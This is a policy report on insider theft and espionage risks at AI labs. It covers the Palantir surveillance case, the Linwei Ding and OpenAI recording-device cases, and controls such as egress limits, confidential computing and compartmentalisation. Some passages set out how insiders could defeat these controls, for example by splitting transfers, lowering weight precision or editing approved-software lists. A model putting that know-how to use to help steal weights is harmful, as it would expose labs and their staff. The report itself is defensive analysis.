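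His first tasks were at two cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto, where he allegedly identified employees and photographed their laptop screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees within range. These assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours, and one involved leaving the laptop somewhere in the middle of the night. Martin reports that it is unclear from the court filings whether any of this produced employee data.

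The handlers then moved on to employees' homes and families. Investigators say the handlers sent D'iu "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive, listing home addresses, relatives, career histories, and each person's "strengths and weaknesses". The handlers told D'iu to pose as a food delivery driver, knock on doors and confirm who lived there. All four addresses in the messages belonged to employees. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that FBI agents later found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes, and profiles of at least three workers.

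On 3 September D'iu allegedly followed a female employee of the company for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco. She took back roads, made irregular turns and tried pulling into a grocery store's car park, but he stayed behind her, making illegal turns and running a red light. She called 911, and the operator told her to drive to a police station. D'iu gave up once she reached an officer, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026).

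Police traced D'iu through the driving licence he had used to rent the car. He told them he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. Palantir gave police security footage showing his car outside the office on earlier days, and possibly two other attempts to follow employees. D'iu then changed cars and phone number and went to Reno on his handlers' orders, but came back several weeks later to continue. The FBI intercepted forged identity documents that his handlers had sent from Kyrgyzstan, and arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the pursuit.

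The FBI says D'iu received three cash payments of $15,000. Couriers paid him after checking the serial number of a dollar bill against a photograph he had sent. The operation would have cost $45,000 plus equipment, which is more than RAND's OC2 budget but a small fraction of its OC3 budget, even though a state was allegedly behind it. D'iu was careless, and had searched Google for the company and its employees' addresses from accounts in his own name. The FBI regards him as one of the "disposable agents" that Russian intelligence increasingly uses abroad.

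D'iu pleaded not guilty in San Francisco on 24 November and remains in custody. His next hearing is on 17 December, and he could face up to 21 years in prison, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026). RIA Novosti also cites a Bloomberg report that no confidential Palantir information leaked.

Prosecutors allege surveillance and harassment, but have not alleged that D'iu or his handlers recruited a Palantir employee or made any employee an offer or a demand. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, called it an operation "to target and harass employees" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*), and a Justice Department official called the alleged conduct an attempt at intimidation.

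The profiles are still what a recruiter would want before approaching someone. Notes on a person's weaknesses and the names of their relatives would help with blackmail, bribery or threats, and a confirmed home address is useful mainly for going there in person. The handlers may have meant to recruit staff later, frighten them into quitting, or do something worse, and the public evidence doesn't show which. At the least, the case suggests that a foreign service can build files on a technology company's staff using one untrained man and a search engine.

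### Why punishment deters coerced employees less

Punishment can deter an employee who is offered a bribe, because they can refuse, keep their job and salary, and weigh the money against the risk of prison. For a coerced employee, refusing may mean harm to a child or a parent. That harm seems imminent and almost certain, while prison is a distant possibility. Raising the maximum sentence for theft of trade secrets from ten years to fifteen would hardly change the decision of someone whose family is threatened with violence.

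When a recruiter blackmails an employee by threatening to report a small favour the employee has done, a heavier legal penalty makes the threat stronger. An employee who faces twelve years in prison has more reason to comply than one who faces a fine. The tougher laws that Taiwan and South Korea have passed to protect chip secrets may therefore deter an engineer who is thinking of selling files, but they also make it easier to blackmail one who has already handed over a page and regrets it.

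Employees who steal secrets under threat may have a defence of duress, but it is narrow. In 1984 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a jury should hear this defence from Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon, a taxi driver from Bogotá who had smuggled cocaine after a trafficker threatened his wife and child. The defence requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a good reason to believe it, and no reasonable chance of escape. Debt or embarrassment would not qualify. Contento-Pachon could argue that he had no escape because he believed the Bogotá police were corrupt. An American engineer who could have called the FBI, or a confidential line at work, would find that much harder to argue.

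### Reporting, amnesty and protection

Taiwan has the most encouraging evidence on reporting. Reports from soldiers whom Chinese agents had tried to recruit led the authorities to 87.5% of the agents they caught, according to a government report described in the Taipei Times. The figure covers only agents who were caught, and agents are less likely to be caught if the soldiers they approach are too frightened to report them. It also doesn't measure how many soldiers kept quiet. Still, it shows that targets can be better than monitoring systems at detecting recruitment attempts, provided they think it is safe to report them.

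A safe reporting channel at an AI lab would have to let a frightened person make contact without the recruiter or their manager noticing, so it shouldn't depend on a work phone or laptop. The person answering should explain what will happen next, including whether and when the police will hear about it. Employees on work visas need a clear answer on whether a report could affect their immigration status, and may need a lawyer whom the lab pays but doesn't instruct.

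A lab can weaken a recruiter's hold on an entrapped employee by offering amnesty. If it promises not to dismiss anyone who quickly and fully admits to a first breach, the recruiter's threat to expose the breach loses most of its force. Staff might take a bribe and then confess to escape the consequences, but a lab can limit this by making them give up the money, and by excluding anyone who comes forward after an investigation has started or who has taken something as serious as the weights. The lab can't promise immunity from prosecution, which only prosecutors can grant. Under China's Counter-Espionage Law, citizens whom a foreign service coerced or lured into spying abroad may similarly escape punishment if they promptly report it to an embassy, or to the authorities once they return, and show remorse.

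A duress signal lets someone appear to comply while silently raising an alarm. Banks and alarm companies have long used special codes for this. At an AI lab, it might be a second PIN that appears to approve a request but freezes the transfer and alerts the security team, or an agreed phrase in a phone call. The Northern Bank officials spent hours among colleagues without telling anyone, presumably because they feared for their families, and they might not have pressed a panic button either. A signal is useful only if employees trust that responders will start by quietly finding the hostages, and that a kidnapper watching the screen will see nothing unusual. Irish police and banks had agreed procedures for such cases. Yet when a gang took hostages in February 2009 to make a young Bank of Ireland employee carry €7.6 million out of a Dublin branch, the justice minister complained that nobody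 had alerted the police until the money was gone.

RAND's report on securing model weights recommends proactive protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, but only at SL5, its highest security level. That seems too late, because teenagers have carried out kidnappings in France and the man accused of following Palantir's staff was an amateur. Cheaper measures, such as paying to remove employees' addresses from people-search websites, telling families whom to call, and agreeing with local police in advance how to handle a threat, make sense at any level. After the 2025 kidnappings, France allowed company directors to hide their home addresses in the public business register.

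A lab can do much less for employees' parents in Shanghai or Moscow. It can advise staff before they travel, press diplomats to help if a government stops someone from leaving, and let an employee move to less sensitive work without damaging their career. Such a move may protect relatives best, because a government gains little by threatening the family of someone who no longer has access to what it wants.

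## Insider theft and spying cases at AI companies

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI lab employee took model weights because of a bribe or threat. Weights have leaked in other ways. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. In both this leak and the Mistral leak a year later, the likely source was someone outside the company with legitimate access, and the leaker gave the files away for free. The best-documented criminal cases involving AI companies' own employees concern designs for Google's data centres and conversations in an OpenAI meeting room, rather than model weights.

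### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run machine learning efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about those chips, Google's own AI chips, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Documents like these could help a company build the machines to train a model, though a thief couldn't use them to run one.

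The Wire China used the trial evidence to trace how Ding met his backers. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies between 2021 and early 2022, with little success. In April 2022 the recruiter proposed a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. The call took place in May, and on 21 May Ding uploaded a first batch of 129 files to a personal Google account.

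In June, Rongshu formally offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. That salary was probably no raise for a Google engineer in California, so the title and equity were more likely the attraction, as they were for some of the chip engineers. Potential investors heard that Ding owned 20% of the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

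The Wire China's account includes no request for files before the first upload, but Yuan showed interest afterwards. In August 2022 he sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal website and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding put him off, saying that the documents were confidential but that what he knew would not be once he had left the job. Many engineers probably believe something similar, which makes them easier to recruit for what they know. By January 2023 Yuan was asking who else Ding could bring in.

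Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, after several investors turned it down, and the main series of uploads ended at about the same time. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme. Prosecutors alleged that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference. On 24 November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing cluster of that size. A few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

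Prosecutors' first charges against him covered more than 500 files. By the trial, they alleged that he had taken more than 1,200 documents, totaling over 14,000 pages and containing 105 trade secrets.

### Why Google took 19 months to notice

Ding pasted text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the company's software uses to recognise sensitive documents. The software was also tracking about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding had kept notes on everything from work projects to self-help books since joining Google, and his lawyers argued that the files were personal notes too.

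Google did catch a later upload, on 2 December 2023, when Ding copied more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, and Google suspected that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him in China on 8 December. Ding said that he wasn't leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment.

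An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office so that Ding seemed to be in California. Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert when a badge and a computer were in different places, but the company missed the mismatch. The intern told the court that colleagues often swiped each other's badges after Google began requiring people to come in.

On 28 or 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, searched his laptop's history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March 2024.

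Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat was "horrific". That seems harsh on the monitoring software, which recorded the uploads but had no obvious reason to flag them, but fairer on the inquiry of 8 December. By then Google knew that the employee had moved files to a personal account, and it had a record of everything he had uploaded before. The search that exposed him three weeks later would presumably have done so then, but the investigator relied on a signed promise.

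### The verdict and the link to the Chinese state

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries the heavier penalty, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Most of their evidence for that came from late 2023. Ding had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and written that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had also looked for partners among state bodies. Lingang Group, a state-owned company, offered to invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part.

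Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The timing mattered because the main uploads had ended that spring. At an earlier hearing, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to say that Ding intended to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded the files.

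The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years' supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence also included a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years, and a Taiwanese court gave the main defendant in the Tokyo Electron case ten years in all. The defence had some strong points on harm. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

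In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law it used covers anyone who engages in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government is behind it, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in these companies. MiraclePlus is an odd target, since prosecutors had portrayed it as one of the parties Ding deceived. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

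### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room that its executives used. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on the product team, had put it there about two days earlier. He had joined in July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the device and who had planted it, and a second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Investigators also allege that Alfozan used chatbots to help plan the recording (Tom's Guide, *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*).

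OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, and federal agents arrested him the same day. He had booked one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their baby to fly to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul on 12 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. A judge had ordered him held without bail in October as a flight risk, but a court released him on bond in late November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

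OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. That may well be true, but a microphone in a meeting room would pick up plans, negotiating positions and technical discussion. The device's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and as of mid-October neither the company nor prosecutors had said whether anyone had read them.

On the question of a sponsor, Constantin noted on 14 October that prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed Alfozan, and had not alleged a motive. Later filings describe several Saudi connections:

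- Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom.
- He used an internal OpenAI search tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.
- The Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets. After that flight fell through, someone in the Saudi military booked them business-class seats to Qatar.

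The first two come from a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), and the third from 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. The defence says the man in the military married into the wife's family, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return. Alfozan's lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the ticket "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

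The searches suggest more interest in OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia than in its models. That could fit a government, a business with a deal to negotiate, or an employee hoping to impress a future boss. When a royal is also starting an AI company, it may be hard even in principle to say whether a state or a rival was recruiting. Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees a decade earlier, but that is not evidence about Alfozan.

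### What former employees say about OpenAI's security

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the device did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Staff complained mainly that each employee could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. A lot of research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

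Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that year that he had written a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign actors. He said he had shared it with board members after a serious incident. OpenAI said it had dismissed him for reasons other than the memo. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives had told staff but not the public.

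Most of these people are anonymous, and those who left after arguments about security are not neutral witnesses. OpenAI disputes part of their account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It also says it has restricted access to sensitive work, which suggests that the complaint about documentation had some basis. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure.

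The sources added that the shared repository was once so dense that it may have deterred some thieves, but that AI agents can now read through it. Ding spent about a year collecting documents page by page. An insider with a good internal search assistant could ask for the relevant ones, much as Alfozan allegedly asked about executives' travel. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, labs will be slow to limit a tool that makes every researcher faster.

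### Lawsuits over staff who changed labs

Labs mostly deal with suspected theft by departing staff through civil lawsuits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model. The company alleged that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, copied confidential files to a personal system in July and accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted in a handwritten statement to taking files. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor.

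A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file an amended version. Jinhua was acquitted in the Micron case for a similar reason. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, also over employees who had moved there.

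Lawsuits like these are weak evidence that employees were recruited to steal. A company that loses a good engineer has reasons to sue even when little was taken, such as slowing a competitor or discouraging other employees from leaving.

### The cases by type

| Case | Type | Material | Outside party | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Self-starting, with a start-up courting him | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Rongshu, then his own company | Outside tip |
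| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Unresolved; possibly state, rival or self-starting (alleged) | Meeting-room conversations | Contacts in Saudi Arabia; no sponsor named in the charge | OpenAI found the device |
| Li, xAI, 2025 | Self-starting; xAI alleges recruitment by a rival | Confidential files on Grok (alleged) | OpenAI, which hired him | xAI's own inquiry |
| Apple against OpenAI, 2026 | Recruited by a rival (alleged) | Trade secrets (alleged) | OpenAI | Apple's complaint |

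Ding's case is the hardest to classify. Someone had approached him, and he started copying files in the month he first spoke to Yuan, which looks like recruitment. But the approach was an ordinary job offer, and he kept the files for his own company after leaving Rongshu. If Yuan had asked for documents in that first call, Ding would count as recruited by a rival. None of the listed cases involves a threat or proven recruitment by a state.

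### How much a handful of cases can show

The known cases are good evidence that employees of AI companies will take secrets when they see a better career elsewhere, and that a large company with elaborate monitoring can miss it. They don't show much about how often anyone bribes or coerces employees. If recruited insiders had stolen from AI labs five times, and each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that the public had heard of none. With 20 such thefts, the chance would be about 1%. On these assumptions, the absence of public cases counts against dozens of thefts but hardly at all against a few. The one in five is a guess, and a lower figure would allow for many more thefts.

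Cases also take time to surface. Almost 22 months passed between Ding's first upload and the public indictment, and the CXMT copying took far longer to reach court. A theft from early 2025 could easily still be secret, and the models trained since then are the most worth stealing. A lab that discovers a bribed employee may also prefer to fire them quietly rather than go through a trial, especially while it is preparing for an IPO.

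The known thefts, like the known bribery cases, are probably the careless ones. Eftimiades said that other cases resemble Ding's but are not quite as blatant, since Ding advertised Google's technology to investors around China. Someone who sold the same files privately would also have passed the 8 December interview, and would have given no presentation in Beijing for anyone to report.

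## What one recruited employee could take, and how access controls limit it

What a recruited employee can take depends first on what they can access for their ordinary work. Linwei Ding could copy documents about Google's chips because his job required him to read them. The engineer accused at OpenAI, by contrast, had no right to enter the executives' conference room and allegedly had to hide a microphone there. Access controls are meant to reduce what employees can access without stopping their work.

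### What each role can reach

The table compares six jobs at a lab that keeps its weights on central servers, as RAND expects at SL2 and above. Real arrangements differ, and one person at a small lab may do several of these jobs.

| Role | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Runs and retrains models through software tools; rarely needs the file itself | Deep knowledge of one area, including what failed |
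| Infrastructure engineer | Runs the servers that store and load the weights; may be able to read the file | Training code and settings |
| Security administrator | No need to read them, but can grant access and change alarms | Can grant access to code and documents |
| Data-centre technician | Handles the machines and drives, usually without a login | Very little |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract requires, from nothing to a great deal | Usually one project or tool |
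| Executive assistant | None | Slides, board papers, calendars and meeting notes |

Researchers can explain why a technique works and what the team tried before it, so they would be the best recruits for someone seeking insights. An infrastructure engineer would be more useful for stealing the weights, even one who couldn't explain what makes the model good.

Security administrators are hard to guard against because every other control relies on lists and alarms that they maintain. A bribed administrator can add someone to the access list without breaking into anything, and the system will treat that person as legitimate. RAND therefore recommends a log of sensitive actions that people can add to but not edit, protected by hardware at SL4.

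A technician has physical access to the machines but usually can't log in to them. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted a civilian US Navy contractor on charges of removing and reselling computers and hard drives, a case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A technician who stole drives from a lab couldn't read them if the lab had encrypted them and kept the keys elsewhere.

Contractors vary widely in what they can access. Cloud providers hold research code, chat and document services store technical discussions, and some security products can read the whole codebase. Staff at any of these companies may have access to more of a lab's secrets than most of its own employees do. Executive assistants can't access the weights and can see little code, but they may file the leadership's slides, which include summaries of the best research.

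Employees can also misuse a model without taking it. Oscar Delaney, Sambhav Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguish three kinds of access in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026): asking a model questions, retraining it, and reading its weights. They want labs to count the staff with each kind and give regulators the figures in confidence, since details of the defences would help a thief. They also want a count of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During a period like that, an employee who could only ask the model questions could still ask them for an outsider, giving the outsider use of a model that isn't available to the public.

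### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest control is to let only a few people read the weights, so that a recruited employee outside that group can't take them. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about how few. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If each person is 98% trustworthy, as Sella Nevo assumes for illustration, cutting the number from 50 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak from about 64% to about 33%, which is still far too high.

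The dispute matters less if staff can do their jobs without reading the weights file. RAND says that at Security Level 3 (SL3), even authorised users should work only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. A customer interface can accept and return text. Researchers who are retraining a model can send in data, receive the results, and send back corrections while the weights stay on the server.

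The lab has to design that interface carefully, because if it returns even one weight per request, someone could copy a large model by calling it a trillion times. A shorter access list also helps recruiters, because anyone who learns the names knows whom to approach. And a short list gives no protection if a second copy of the file has a longer one, which is why SL3 allows only a few centrally managed copies and bars researchers from making their own.

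Just-in-time privileged access, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place at ISL3, limits when employees have administrative rights. An engineer gets these rights for a stated reason, such as a repair ticket, and the system withdraws them after a set period and keeps a record.

If 50 engineers hold permanent access to the weights, they have 50 × 8,760, or 438,000, hours of access a year. If each instead gets access only for the ten four-hour sessions they need, the total falls to 2,000 hours, a cut of more than 99%. Any activity outside a session becomes suspicious, and a password loses most of its value to a buyer. The operator at C&M Software sold his login weeks before the theft, and the thieves could have done much less with a login that didn't carry permanent access.

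Temporary access tied to a repair ticket does little against an insider who steals during a real repair. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over an internal network running at 10 gigabits per second, so a four-hour session leaves plenty of time. An insider can also invent a reason for access if nobody checks whether the ticket describes a real fault.

### The two-person rule

At a lab, the two-person rule would cover copying the weights, changing the access list and releasing a key. RAND includes approval by several people among its SL3 controls for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for it at ISL4 for the most sensitive insights, and at ISL5 for carrying data from one protected area to another. The rule stops a lone insider, whether bribed or coerced, and makes recruitment harder because two people would have to cooperate.

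Colleagues may come to approve each other's requests as a courtesy, though. Employees at Google swiped each other's badges so routinely that an intern did it for Ding. An engineer who receives 30 approval requests a day, most of them from friends, will soon stop reading them. The second person also has to understand a request well enough to spot a problem, which is hard when it is a few hundred lines of code. The rule also fails if a gang threatens both people, as happened at Northern Bank.

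Cryptography can make a rule requiring several people's approval harder to bend. In a threshold scheme, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive keys, the lab splits a key into shares and gives them to different people or machines. The key works only when a set number of shares, say three out of five, are combined. An administrator can't waive this requirement for a colleague in a hurry, because no one holds the whole key. The key still works, though, if any of the three people who took part were coerced.

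### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects a file while it is stored or sent. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone with full control of the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip also proves which software it is running, and the lab's key server releases the decryption key only to software on an approved list.

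Confidential computing lets a verified program, instead of a person, access the weights. An infrastructure engineer who controls the server, or an employee of the cloud company that owns it, can switch the machine off but can't read the weights. This makes it the best technical protection against recruits in the roles that worry labs most, and the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. It is part of SL4, and in mid-2024 RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production use.

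An insider could get around confidential computing by changing which software is approved. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can add one that leaks data, so additions also need a second person's approval. Mistakes in approved code can leak data too. With physical access to the hardware, researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by freezing memory or using lasers, but few insiders have the skills and equipment to do this. Confidential computing also can't stop a researcher who wrote the training code from describing it to others from memory.

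### Egress limits and the size of a secret

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The cap applies regardless of who sends the data or why, so it works the same way against a bribed engineer, a coerced one and a hacker using an engineer's password.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying it would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. By then the model would be several generations old.

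A 500-word, one-page description of a training technique takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the same limit would delay it by a quarter of a second.

| Limit | 1 TB of weights | One-page technique (3 KB) |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit link | 13 minutes | Under a second |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | Under a second |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | Under a second |
| 1 MB a day | About 2,700 years | About 4 minutes |

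To keep a page of text from leaving the lab for a whole day, a cap on outgoing data would have to be under 3 kilobytes, which would block an ordinary email. No usable cap can therefore protect insights.

Stealing the weights could also take less than 1,000 days. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could store each parameter in half a byte and finish in 500 days. If the lab sets a separate limit for each employee, ten accomplices could take the full-size weights in 100 days, so the limit has to cover all data leaving the system. An administrator could raise a limit that exists only in software, which is presumably why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.

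Legitimate traffic is the larger difficulty. Suppose a public chatbot sends 100 million people 1,000 tokens each per day. At about four bytes a token, that is 400 gigabytes of permitted output a day. Someone who could hide pieces of the weights throughout that traffic could get a 1-terabyte file out in two and a half days. A lab can't cap such a service at 1 gigabyte, so it also has to control the form of the output.

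RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about rate limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no drawbacks, and others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. Each side may have been picturing a different system. Little data needs to leave a cluster that trains models or stores finished ones, so a tight cap there should barely affect researchers. The sceptics have a better case about the servers that answer the public.

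### Removable media

A limit on network egress doesn't stop someone from copying files to a drive. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes under three hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs ban USB drives and similar media at ISL3, except under tightly monitored exceptions, and restrict printing, screenshots and copying text into other programs. At ISL4, staff would leave phones, watches and personal laptops outside secure areas, and guards may search staff on the way out.

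A ban on USB devices stops the least sophisticated recruited insiders, who have been told to copy files to a memory stick and hand them over. It also protects well-meaning employees. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone else remote control of the computer, and an employee could plug one in as a favour without knowing what it is.

The chip cases show the limits of the ban. Tokyo Electron's recruit photographed screens at TSMC, and the researcher accused of copying Samsung's recipe allegedly wrote it out by hand. Even outsiders, who are more likely than a recruited employee to look out of place, can often read sensitive information in an office. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, testers posing as ordinary visitors or staff looked around offices at 46 companies in eight countries for such information. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, according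 to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and about half the time they needed less than 15 minutes.

### Why insights are harder to protect

The table of transfer times shows one reason weights are easier to protect than insights. Another is that a lab can order its staff to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out every attack that starts with someone's laptop. It can't confine insights this way, because researchers have to write code, read results and talk to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

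Restricting access to code still leaves the documents and the people who wrote them exposed, which is why the RAND team declined to match particular controls to particular kinds of insight. Access controls do little about five of the six routes to theft that the team added to the earlier list for weights. These five involve watching, listening or talking: elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over shoulders.

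A lab also cannot protect only its model weights or only its insights. The team treats protecting the weights as a starting point for protecting insights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

### Compartmentalisation

A lab can't keep every insight in one guarded place, but it can make sure that no single employee has access to them all. Under compartmentalisation, employees can see a project's information only if they belong to that project. A lab might separate new architectures from data preparation methods, or current products from future research plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central organising principle for protecting insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that it was essential.

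Suppose all 500 researchers at a lab can see every technique. If the lab instead splits the researchers and the techniques evenly among ten separate groups, only 50 people know each technique, and one recruited researcher can give away only a tenth of the techniques. An attacker who wants all of them needs ten recruits. If every researcher belongs to two groups, 100 people know each technique and five recruits could be enough, so adding people to extra groups quickly weakens the protection.

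ISL2 relies on managers to share sensitive work only with people who need it. ISL3 adds written membership lists, codewords for each compartment, software that enforces the lists, and monitoring of data moving between compartments. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. At ISL5, nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

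Limiting each group's access to its own projects is the main defence against a recruit backed by a state, because it limits the damage when somebody eventually agrees to help. It works less well if the recruiter wants one particular idea, since a single recruit in the right group is enough. People whose jobs span several groups are another weakness. Research directors have to compare projects, infrastructure engineers run systems that every group uses, and an executive assistant may see summaries of everything. At many labs, colleagues from different teams also eat lunch together and may talk about their work.

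To make leaks easier to trace, if not to prevent, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving each person or team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, for instance with one altered setting in a training recipe. If that version turns up elsewhere, the lab knows which person or team to investigate. Unlike most controls, this still works when someone photographs the screen, because the difference is in the text. The method fails if the thief explains the idea in their own words or compares two copies.

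### What levels 3 to 5 would cost

The main drawback of these controls is that they slow research and make it harder to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden as minimal at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable at ISL3, and likely to reshape how the organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5.

At ISL3, researchers can't use their own devices for research, may lose access to work email on their phones, and must clear their desks and whiteboards. They need permission to see another team's work, and a security review before they update outside software that sensitive systems depend on. Defence contractors and other regulated companies already follow similar rules. The rules would still slow research at an AI lab, because a researcher who can't see another team's work may spend a month repeating an experiment that failed there last year.

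At ISL4, secure buildings have no Wi-Fi, and systems running the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet. Employees can work remotely only from approved fixed offices. They need approval for foreign travel, and reviewers check their papers and posts before publication. Two-person approval also becomes routine. If 100 researchers each make five requests a day and each request takes a colleague ten minutes, the lab spends about 83 hours a day on approvals, or the working time of ten people. Spending only one minute on each request would reduce that to one person's working time but make the approvals nearly useless.

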